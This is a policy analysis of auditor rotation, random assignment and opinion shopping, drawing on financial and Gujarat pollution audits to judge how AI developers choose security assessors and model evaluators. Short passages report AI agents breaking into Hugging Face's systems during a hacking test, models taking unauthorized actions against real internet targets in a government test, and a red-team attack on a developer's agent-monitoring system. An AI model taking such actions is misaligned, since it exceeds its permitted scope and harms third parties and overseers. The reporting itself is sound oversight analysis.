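The professional body for American accountants introduced partner rotation in 1978, with a limit of seven years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made rotation a legal requirement and shortened the limit to five. Congress also considered requiring companies to change audit firms, but in 2003 the GAO advised waiting to see how well the act's other reforms worked.

In August 2011 the PCAOB reopened the question of mandatory rotation with a concept release, a document used to request comments before a regulator proposes a rule. It received 684 letters, most of them opposed to rotation. Commenters objected to the cost and the loss of auditors' knowledge of their clients, and some also warned that rotation might increase opinion shopping. Reid and Carcello found that American share prices tended to fall on news that made a rotation rule more likely, so investors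 apparently expected the rule's costs to exceed its benefits.

In 2013 the House of Representatives passed the Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act, which would have forbidden the PCAOB to require rotation. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB still did not propose a rule. The Brookings Institution's *An intermediate approach to the auditor rotation issue* had suggested a compromise in which companies would invite bids every 15 years and the incumbent could compete. An auditor would then know that a rival might soon examine its work, but a company could keep a good auditor.

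### How many assessors would rotation need?

Large companies can usually choose among at least four audit firms, but AI developers may have fewer qualified assessors to choose from. In a hypothetical market, five developers need security audits, and five assessors can do them. Each assessor has enough specialists for one developer at a time. Contracts last five years, and one ends each year.

When the first contract ends, the other four assessors are busy, so the only one available is the firm the developer has to leave. A sixth assessor would give the developer one candidate, and a seventh would give it the two that EU law requires. If each assessor could serve two developers at once, five would be enough.

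| Qualified assessors | Candidates if each serves one developer | Minimum number of candidates if each serves two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Too few to serve everyone | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 |

If all five contracts ended on the same day, the developers could swap assessors. But four of them might swap among themselves, leaving only the fifth developer's old assessor available to it.

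The real number would probably be higher. An assessor that has sold security software to a developer can't independently examine that developer, so the market needs another. Shorter terms can add one more, because with three-year terms and a four-year break, a developer's previous assessor still can't return when the next change is due. Five developers could then need nine assessors, if each assessor can serve only one developer at a time.

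Even with enough assessors, rotation might not end shopping. If two of them are lenient, a developer can alternate between them forever while still complying with the rule.

Rotation might still do more good in a small market than in a large one. Gietzmann and Sen concluded in 2002, from a theoretical model, that it is worthwhile only where there are few clients and each matters a great deal to its auditor. An assessor whose only client is one developer is in that position, and has a strong reason to please it. But when its term ends, the assessor will have to bid for work from the other four developers. If they prefer leniency, a reputation for strictness could lose the assessor more work under rotation than if it could keep its client.

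Rotating security assessors also creates a risk that rotating financial auditors mostly does not, because each new assessor learns where a developer's defenses are weak. With three-year terms, four firms rather than one would learn this within ten years, giving thieves more places to steal it from.

Changing who leads the assessment would bring in a fresh reviewer without requiring another firm, although the firm would still want to keep its client. A fixed term with protection from dismissal would not need spare assessors either. Under a rule like the EU's, Larkspur could not have used its dislike of the draft as grounds for ending its first assessment in May. It claimed to be saving money, so it would have had to persuade a regulator that this was the real reason and a good enough one.

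## What changes when someone else chooses and pays the auditor?

A fixed term protects an auditor from dismissal, but the company still picks the auditor at the start of the term and pays its fee. Removing that influence requires that an outsider choose the auditor and that the fee not depend on what the auditor reports. The best test of this comes from pollution audits in India, and Korea has tried part of it in financial audits.

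### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in western India, has some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

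The system had many of the usual safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

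Prices were further evidence of this. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) to carry out, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as 10,000, a price at which they were probably inventing at least some of the measurements.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

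- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

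Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the colleges' measurements.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
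| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not eliminate them. For soot and dust, auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. They placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors still placed 39 percent there, while the colleges found 14 percent.

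In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the improvement did not come from giving the work to more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four researchers' own network, reports a 28 percent reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The size of the reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

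Accurate reports seem to have led only the dirtiest plants to clean up, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because plants with smaller violations had little to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, compared with over 70 percent where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

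### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required different groups for randomly assigned auditors, higher fees and repeat measurements, and 473 plants were too few to divide that way. The results therefore do not prove that taking away the plants' choice of auditor would have been enough by itself.

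Assigning auditors, paying them more, or checking their measurements would probably not have been enough alone. An assigned auditor who earned only 24,000 rupees would still have lost money by measuring properly. Without checks, auditors could have kept a higher fee and still not measured properly. If the regulator had repeated measurements but let plants keep choosing their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients.

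Checking auditors' work and paying them for accuracy both seem to have mattered. When accuracy pay began in 2010, the pollution reported by auditors under the new system rose about 0.26 standard deviations above its earlier trend, and there was no similar jump under the old system. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately if a college had recently repeated their measurements at another client. But the researchers did not randomize either comparison, so something else may have contributed.

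According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015. Plants now pay a fixed fee, and software assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national system still needs repeat audits by regulators and pooled fees, so that plants don't pay their auditors directly.

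Whether the benefits last is less certain. Duflo and colleagues followed the plants for only two years and warned that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Korea appoints the auditor but the company pays

Korea's financial regulator has assigned auditors to problem companies since 1991, according to *New Auditors' Decisions for Released Firms from the Mandatory Auditor Designation Rule* (2013). After a 2015 accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding, a law that took effect in November 2018 extended the practice to companies with no known problems. Under this rule, known as periodic designation, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must accept the regulator's choice for the next three, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*.

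A company can't shop for an auditor during those three years. It can during the other six, but its auditor knows, as with rotation, that another firm will eventually examine the same accounts.

Most of the available studies suggest that designation improved audits. Kim and Kim found in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* that companies with designated auditors did less to smooth their reported profits from year to year. A Korean study, *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*, compared designated companies with others before and after the rule began and found a significant improvement. The before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of the two groups because it accounts for lasting differences between them.

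Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that an evaluation of the reforms found that unexplained accruals fell sharply and auditors asked for more corrections to the accounts. Companies replied that designated auditors may simply have insisted on the most conventional treatment of every item. The increase in corrections could mean that auditors caught more errors or that they rejected reasonable judgments.

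Companies complain most about cost. The average audit fee for a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021. Designation can't explain all of the increase, because the same law introduced standard audit hours, which made auditors do more work. But *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, in Asia Economy, reports that companies also lost bargaining power. A company that must hire a particular auditor can't threaten to go elsewhere if the price is too high. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee before it assigned the auditor.

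The rule may be changed or abolished. The regulator will reconsider it from scratch starting in 2027, according to the Korean newspaper report *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (Edaily, 2026). The report mentions research that could not confirm any improvement in quality, and fears that audit firms will bid too low once companies can choose again. *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토* (Park, 2026) reports that the regulator also plans to examine companies whose audit hours have fallen sharply. Audit firms are competing harder for clients, and companies are demanding lower fees because auditors now use AI.

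Temporary designation may only pause the pressures that arise when companies choose and pay their own auditors, because a company that resents three years of high fees has a reason to look for a cheap auditor in the fourth.

### Who would influence the auditor instead?

An auditor who no longer depends on the company will depend on whoever assigns the work or controls the money. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay for AI audits, including payment by insurers and an industry levy, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence.

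Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they care only about the losses they cover. In the earlier example, fixing Larkspur's research cluster would cost $30 million but save shareholders only an expected $20 million. An insurer that covered only Larkspur's own loss would save no more than that, so it would do better to raise the premium than to insist on the fix. If it also covered the harm to everyone else, the fix would save it $220 million. But Larkspur would have little reason to buy that much cover unless the law made it liable for the harm.

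Competition could also make an insurer less willing to insist on a strict assessor, since a developer that dislikes one insurer's assessor can ask another insurer for a quote. The American life insurers that bought private credit ratings show that an insurer may even want a flattering opinion, if regulators use that opinion to set the insurer's capital requirements.

Under a levy, every company pays into a common fund regardless of what its auditor concludes. Influence over the auditors then passes to whoever runs the fund. If the companies run it together, they may all prefer lenient audits, and if contributions are voluntary, the largest contributor can threaten to leave. An independent board would be safer if the companies did not appoint it.

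A stock exchange could appoint auditors for the companies it lists. But exchanges earn fees from those companies and compete for new ones, so an exchange known for strict auditors might lose business. It would also have no power over a developer that isn't listed.

A regulator doesn't need to attract companies, but it has interests of its own. If the public blames it for every breach but never notices when an auditor fails a company unfairly, auditors who want more assignments may learn to fail companies that deserve to pass. A government that favors a company could instead press auditors to pass it when it deserves to fail. Random assignment limits both kinds of pressure because officials can't reward an auditor with more work, though they could still remove it from the list of approved firms.

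Government inspectors could also do the work instead of private auditors. Their pay would not depend on the company, but they would answer to their superiors and might hope for jobs in the industry later. Gujarat had introduced private audits because its inspections seemed to be failing. When researchers there tested more frequent inspections, compliance improved only modestly, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Inspectors had to visit and threaten many extra plants to get a few of them to clean up.

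### Could it work for security audits?

Having an outsider assign assessors would make a clean letter more trustworthy even if some assessors remained lenient. In the earlier example, if every inadequate developer hires a lenient assessor that passes half of them, a reader should be about 82 percent confident that a developer with a clean letter is adequate. Suppose an outsider instead assigns each developer at random to one of five assessors, one lenient and four that each pass 20 percent of inadequate developers. Then 26 percent of inadequate developers would pass, and the reader's confidence would rise to about 90 percent. Assessors would also no longer get extra work by being lenient.

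The outsider would also have to set the audit's scope. Gujarat's rules specified which pollutants to measure and what the report had to contain. If Larkspur had to accept an assigned assessor but could still exclude its research cluster, it could get the same misleading letter without shopping for an assessor.

A security audit is harder to repeat than a pollution test. A college in Gujarat could sample the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but no instrument measures the security of a data center. A second team can check particular facts, such as how many people have permission to copy the model weights, but the developer may have changed the permissions since the first visit. A second attempt to break in may fail because the defenses are good or because the team missed a weakness.

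Paying for accuracy is riskier where experts often disagree. If two honest assessors each judge 80 percent of a developer's controls correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 32 percent of them. If their pay depended on agreement, they would lose money for honest differences and might start guessing what the other would write.

Another way to test an assessor is to plant a problem for it to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes the conditions and sees whether the inspector reports the change. In a security audit, the body that assigns the assessor could have a known flaw added to a test system, such as an account with far too much access. Missing the flaw would count against the assessor. But a few employees would have to know about the flaw, and one of them might warn the assessor.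 The test also could not show whether the assessor would find a subtler flaw or insist on an expensive repair.

Finding enough qualified assessors may be the first obstacle. More audit firms wanted to join the Gujarat scheme than it could use, and 42 were active in the first year. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff doing evaluations at the start of 2026. Most assessments concerned the models rather than the companies' security. Some of the few people who could assess a data center will have worked for the developer or a rival. If the work requires a government security clearance, the agency that grants clearances will partly decide who can be an assessor.

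Frequent reassignment, like rotation, also exposes a developer's secrets to more assessors. If each developer were assigned one of five assessors at random every year, an average of 3.7 of them would see its defenses within six years. With three-year assignments, the average would be 1.8. Longer assignments would also give an assessor time to understand a complicated company, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest them for financial audits. Repeat checks would expose the defenses to even more people, though a second team could work at the developer's site and take no documents away.

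A developer may have a legitimate reason to refuse an assessor, for instance if the assessor also works for a competitor. But a broad right to refuse would let the developer shop for a favorable opinion again. Suppose one of the five assessors is lenient, and the outsider draws three names. With no say in the choice, the developer would get the lenient assessor 20 percent of the time. If it could choose among the three, it could hire the lenient assessor 60 percent of the time. If it could strike out one name, and the outsider then drew from the remaining two, it would get the lenient assessor at most 30 percent of the time. Requiring a written reason for each refusal would make it harder to strike out an assessor merely for being strict.

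## Do AI developers who choose their own assessors face the same pressures?

AI developers who hire their own assessors face much the same pressures as companies that hire their own auditors, and fewer rules restrain them. But there is no documented case of a developer shopping for a favorable assessor. In late 2026 the leading developers still mostly chose their own assessors, and they disclosed much more about the outsiders who tested their models than about those who tested their security.

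### Two kinds of assessor

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) then brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check what the agents had done on OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, to work on an assessment of the agents' behavior.

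A security assessor looks at a developer's networks, buildings and staff to judge whether somebody could steal a model, while an evaluator of model behavior looks at what the model can do and whether it might act against people's wishes. Evaluators often work over an ordinary connection to the model and never see where the developer keeps the weights. A reader who finds the name of METR, an evaluator of model behavior, in a developer's report could easily but wrongly conclude that METR had vouched for the developer's security.

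Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that when AI developers shared private information with outsiders, it was generally so the outsiders could evaluate what a model could do, for instance with biological weapons or hacking. Outsiders gave much less scrutiny to the protection of model weights.

### Who examines OpenAI's security

OpenAI lists the outside checks on its security in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. They include SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether controls worked over a period of time, ISO 27001 certification, and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The framework doesn't name the firms involved. OpenAI also says that it "may" ask outside experts whether its safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

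OpenAI named one tester in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025): SpecterOps, a firm that simulates attacks, was continuously testing OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI published no results. The two companies were also working together on training material to improve the security skills of OpenAI's models.

They have since become closer. In April 2026, SpecterOps (2026) and CrowdStrike joined a program that gives security companies controlled access to OpenAI's models for cyber defense. By June, SpecterOps was a partner in a second program and planned to build OpenAI's models into BloodHound, its software for finding the routes an attacker could take through a network.

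A tester in this position could lose more than its testing fee by displeasing OpenAI. Audit firms that also sold consulting to their clients had the same problem. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing about twice its audit fee if it quarreled with Enron over the accounts.

There is no sign that SpecterOps has been lenient with OpenAI. A company that privately pays someone to attack it usually wants to know where it is weak, and OpenAI has not published a SpecterOps verdict that leniency could have made more favorable. Developers are more tempted to shop for a lenient assessor when they need a result to show others, such as a SOC 2 report.

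### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. An appendix to the August 2026 edition lists ten controls that protect the company's model weights, including approval by two people before anyone can access the weights and limits on how much data can leave the network. A security practitioner's review, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not reveal which.

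The public therefore knows quite a lot about the controls but little about who has tested them. In its 2024 plans for these protections, Anthropic said it intended to use a wide range of outside penetration-testing experts, but it named none (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has more detailed rules for the outsiders who review the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. A reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income and success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with it. Reviewers can publish their criticisms, including of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential information.

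These are better protections than most financial auditors had before 2002, but they apply only when a review takes place. Anthropic must get a review if a report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much of the report that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. It had not requested one for the August report, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the trust should request one next time at the latest.

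Under the policy, reviewers should also have experience testing models for dangerous abilities. Someone with that background may not be able to judge whether a data center is secure. Anthropic can divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, but the selection criteria don't require any of them to understand network security.

### Unnamed assessors and private contracts

Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without identifying the assessors, according to Brundage and colleagues. Outsiders usually can't tell whether those assessors are free to discuss their work. Anonymity also weakens the main restraint on leniency, because an unnamed assessor can't lose its reputation over a false pass. If the developer switched to a more lenient assessor, the developer's next report might not reveal the change.

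Google has tried to make one kind of test harder to influence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. That stops a developer from preparing its model for the prompts or running them first to see how the model will do, but it doesn't affect who picks the evaluator.

Evaluators' contracts with developers are usually confidential, but OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts with pre-release testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under these terms, the evaluator's work and the contract terms both count as OpenAI's confidential information. The evaluator may publish research based on the work only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing.

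OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and correct factual errors, and several critical evaluators have published reports after such a review. But an evaluator dismissed under this contract would probably need OpenAI's permission to release an unfavorable draft. By contrast, an American auditor who loses a client writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the client's account.

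The developer can also decide which question to ask. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it asked METR and others to review its methods for testing how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them for harm. METR (2025) said that it had not assessed the models' overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. Readers of METR's report could see those limits, but would more easily miss them in a one-line statement that METR had reviewed the release.

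A developer that expects a bad result can also decline to be assessed instead of looking for a lenient assessor. Public companies must have an auditor, but Brundage and colleagues describe participation in AI assessments as voluntary, and say that Meta, Mistral and xAI participate less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How the setting compares with financial audit

| | Financial auditor | Security assessor | Evaluator of model behavior |
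|---|---|---|---|
| Why the client wants a good result | Share price, loans, managers' pay | Contracts with customers, trust of investors and governments | Releasing a model on time, public trust |
| Number of clients | Often hundreds | Often many, but few frontier developers | A handful of developers |
| Dependence on the client | Fees, and sometimes consulting | Fees, and sometimes access to models or a partnership | Access to future models, and sometimes fees |
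| Precision of the standard | Detailed rules, with room for judgment | Detailed for ordinary systems, thin for model weights | No agreed standard |
| Liability for a false pass | Lawsuits and regulators' penalties | Less certain, since a theft may stay hidden | Less certain, since methods vary so much |
| What the public sees | A signed opinion | Often just the name of a certificate | Sometimes a full report, after the developer's review |
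| Record of changes | A public filing within four business days | No comparable filing | No comparable filing |

Evaluators are more exposed than audit firms to the loss of a single client. An audit firm with 100 equally valuable clients loses 1 percent of its business when one leaves, while an evaluator that works with four developers loses a quarter of its access. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators may feel pressure to soften their conclusions or avoid certain disclosures, because they need developers' cooperation to test the next model. In DeAngelo's theory, an auditor gives in to protect future fees, but even an evaluator that charges nothing can have future access to protect.

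Security firms with many corporate customers depend less on any one AI developer's fees. A firm such as SpecterOps could stop working for OpenAI and still have plenty of work, although stopping would be harder once its own products ran on OpenAI's models.

Some industries don't leave audits entirely to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear plants' computer systems and company accounts. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, compliance was costly to check, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm.

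Stein and colleagues still suggested leaving security audits of AI developers to private firms under public oversight, because such audits are well established in other industries. This reasoning makes sense for office laptops and customer databases, but it is less convincing for model weights, which have all four features that led governments to take over auditing elsewhere.

### Why a vague standard makes shopping pay

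Assessors who measure a developer's security identically can still disagree about how much is enough. Suppose they all correctly score Larkspur, the AI developer with the insecure research cluster, at 60 points out of 100. Under a detailed standard, every assessor's pass mark lies between 68 and 72, so Larkspur fails no matter how many it tries. Under a vague standard, an assessor's honest pass mark is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 90. The average pass mark is still 70, but each assessor has a 25 percent chance of passing Larkspur. If Larkspur tries three, it has a 58 percent chance of getting a clean letter.

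The vague standard also hurts good developers. A developer that deserves 75 points would always pass under the detailed standard but fails its first assessment 38 percent of the time under the vague one. It then has a good reason to ask another assessor, and developers shopping for a favorable opinion can use the same reason as an excuse.

Much of the disagreement is about which attackers a developer must be able to stop. Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that attack through previously unknown flaws. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic concedes that it can't yet stop attackers like these and believes no other frontier developer can either. An assessor who accepted this scope could give Anthropic a clean opinion, but one who thought the most valuable models needed protection from foreign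 governments could not.

The developer can also change the standard. Until May 2025, Anthropic's standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. That month it broadened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. An assessor might have failed the company's defenses against insiders under the old wording and passed them under the new one. Anthropic recorded the change in its public log, so careful readers could allow for it. In a confidential audit, nobody outside would know about such a change unless the letter described the scope.

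The amount of testing matters too, because testers who fail to break in may have missed a flaw. Suppose a team has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in each week of testing. A two-week test will miss the flaw 81 percent of the time, and an eight-week test 43 percent. If the standard doesn't set a minimum length, a developer can improve its chances of a favorable report by buying a shorter test, even from an honest firm.

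Standards for evaluating model behavior are no clearer. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard defined a rigorous AI audit as of September 2026.

### What makes shopping harder

A developer looking for a lenient specialist has few to choose from. By Brundage and colleagues' rough count, METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. These groups get more requests than they can handle, and they choose projects partly by how risky the system is and how much they expect to learn. They don't bid against each other for clients as the big accounting firms did in the 1980s. A developer that fell out with one group would also struggle to hide it from the others.

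The scarcity of assessors limits opinion shopping less in conventional security work, where many firms offer SOC 2 audits and penetration tests. A small field also has its own conflicts of interest, because the people who examine developers may later want to work for them. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should check developers' claims, had joined Anthropic by the time it came out, and another had joined OpenAI.

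Some evaluators also refuse developers' money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results, but some decline. They still need developers to give them access, but they can stop working with a developer without laying anyone off, as long as their donors keep funding them. Donors who fund independent testing have reason to drop an evaluator that seems too friendly to developers.

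METR has shown that an evaluator can be blunt. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic doesn't seem to have held this against METR. In August, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning to work with METR on an independent review of several recent incidents.

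METR has also done work for Anthropic that is closer to security testing. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. This shows that a developer will sometimes invite and disclose findings that make it look bad.

Governments have their own access, and they don't depend on developers for money. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. In July 2026 it ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with some of their safeguards removed. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real targets on the internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute published this before Anthropic had seen the transcripts, and mainly as a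 result, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

OpenAI also lets British and American government teams test its products for security flaws. This makes it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly assessor, but the arrangement is voluntary, and a team that tests a product may learn nothing about who can copy the weights behind it. Customers can also try to break a product they are considering, but they can't inspect the developer's research clusters.

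Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that developers go further and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but could not suppress a finding just because it was unfavorable.

Two critics told Krywko that this would compromise the evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thought that evaluators who had a desk and joined staff for drinks on Fridays would find it hard to criticize people who had become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expected commercial and political motives to influence the redactions. Almost every important detail in a security audit is sensitive, so a developer would almost always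 have a legitimate reason to redact one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely on a developer's employees to tell them where to look. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can do this (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the explanation he heard was a problem with how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open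 disagreement about safety.

OpenAI denies that it punished them for raising concerns. The firings, it says, "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. A developer that guards valuable secrets needs rules about what employees may tell outsiders, and has to enforce them even against people with good intentions. But if employees come to believe that speaking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less. Even an evaluator who isn't lenient might then reach too favorable a conclusion, because nobody mentioned the problem.

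The dispute is a reason to worry about pressure on contacts between employees and evaluators, but it is not evidence of opinion shopping, since nobody has alleged that OpenAI tried to replace METR or find an evaluator who would reach a more favorable conclusion. METR's role also concerned the behavior of OpenAI's models, so the dispute is even weaker evidence of how the company chooses its security assessors.

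### Why the lack of a known case means little

Even if opinion shopping were common among AI developers, there would probably be no documented case. Suppose each instance had a 5 percent chance of becoming public. If five developers had each shopped once, there would be a 77 percent chance that none of these instances had become public. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a particular developer had shopped should lower that estimate only to about 49 percent after finding no documented case.

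The statistical methods that revealed shopping in financial auditing won't help much either. They need data on thousands of annual decisions, including the auditor and the opinion for each. Five developers with one security assessment a year would produce only 50 observations in a decade, even if they published every result. Evidence of shopping is more likely to come from a lawsuit, a leak or an assessor who is free to explain why an engagement ended.

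## Would the AI audit laws of 2026 prevent shopping?

Most of the AI audit rules that lawmakers wrote in 2026 would not require anyone to explain why an engagement ended. They do more to restrict how a developer pays its assessor than how it chooses or dismisses one. The most ambitious, a bill in the US Congress, would make it hard for the largest developers to hide a finished report that was unfavorable, but they could still dismiss the assessor before the report was finished.

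### Where the rules stand

In May 2026 Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to have yearly independent audits from January 2028. The official summary, which appears in the legislation database LegiScan under *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), lists rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. It doesn't mention an outside body to appoint auditors, auditor rotation, or a duty to report an auditor's dismissal.

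Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, in the US House on July 23. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan showed no further action by September 9. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the following week that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the July provisions may change. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

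The federal bill could also stop the Illinois audits before they start. It would bar states from imposing new catastrophic-risk audit obligations on developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to the same office's *What They're Saying*.

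Lawmakers have also drafted audit rules in New York (S10373) and California, where SB 813 deals with standards for AI auditors and AB 1405 with a register of them. A register can help a customer check who an assessor is, but it doesn't by itself show which developers have hired or dismissed that assessor.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (TNW, October 2026) reports that the draft would let evaluators work without a license, so the government could not punish a lenient evaluator by revoking its license.

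Developers that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The developer picks the evaluator but must justify its choice to the European Commission's AI Office. This part of the code concerns how models behave, so an evaluation under it may not cover who can copy the weights.

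### The yearly compliance audit

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, which is its published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer protects its unpublished model weights, so the audit is partly a security audit. The requirement would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

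They must also have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise that threshold but not lower it. A developer that trained an equally capable model with less computing power would therefore escape the audit.

The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report. It doesn't stop the developer from giving next year's contract to another auditor, and DeAngelo thought the risk of losing future work would tempt an auditor to give in.

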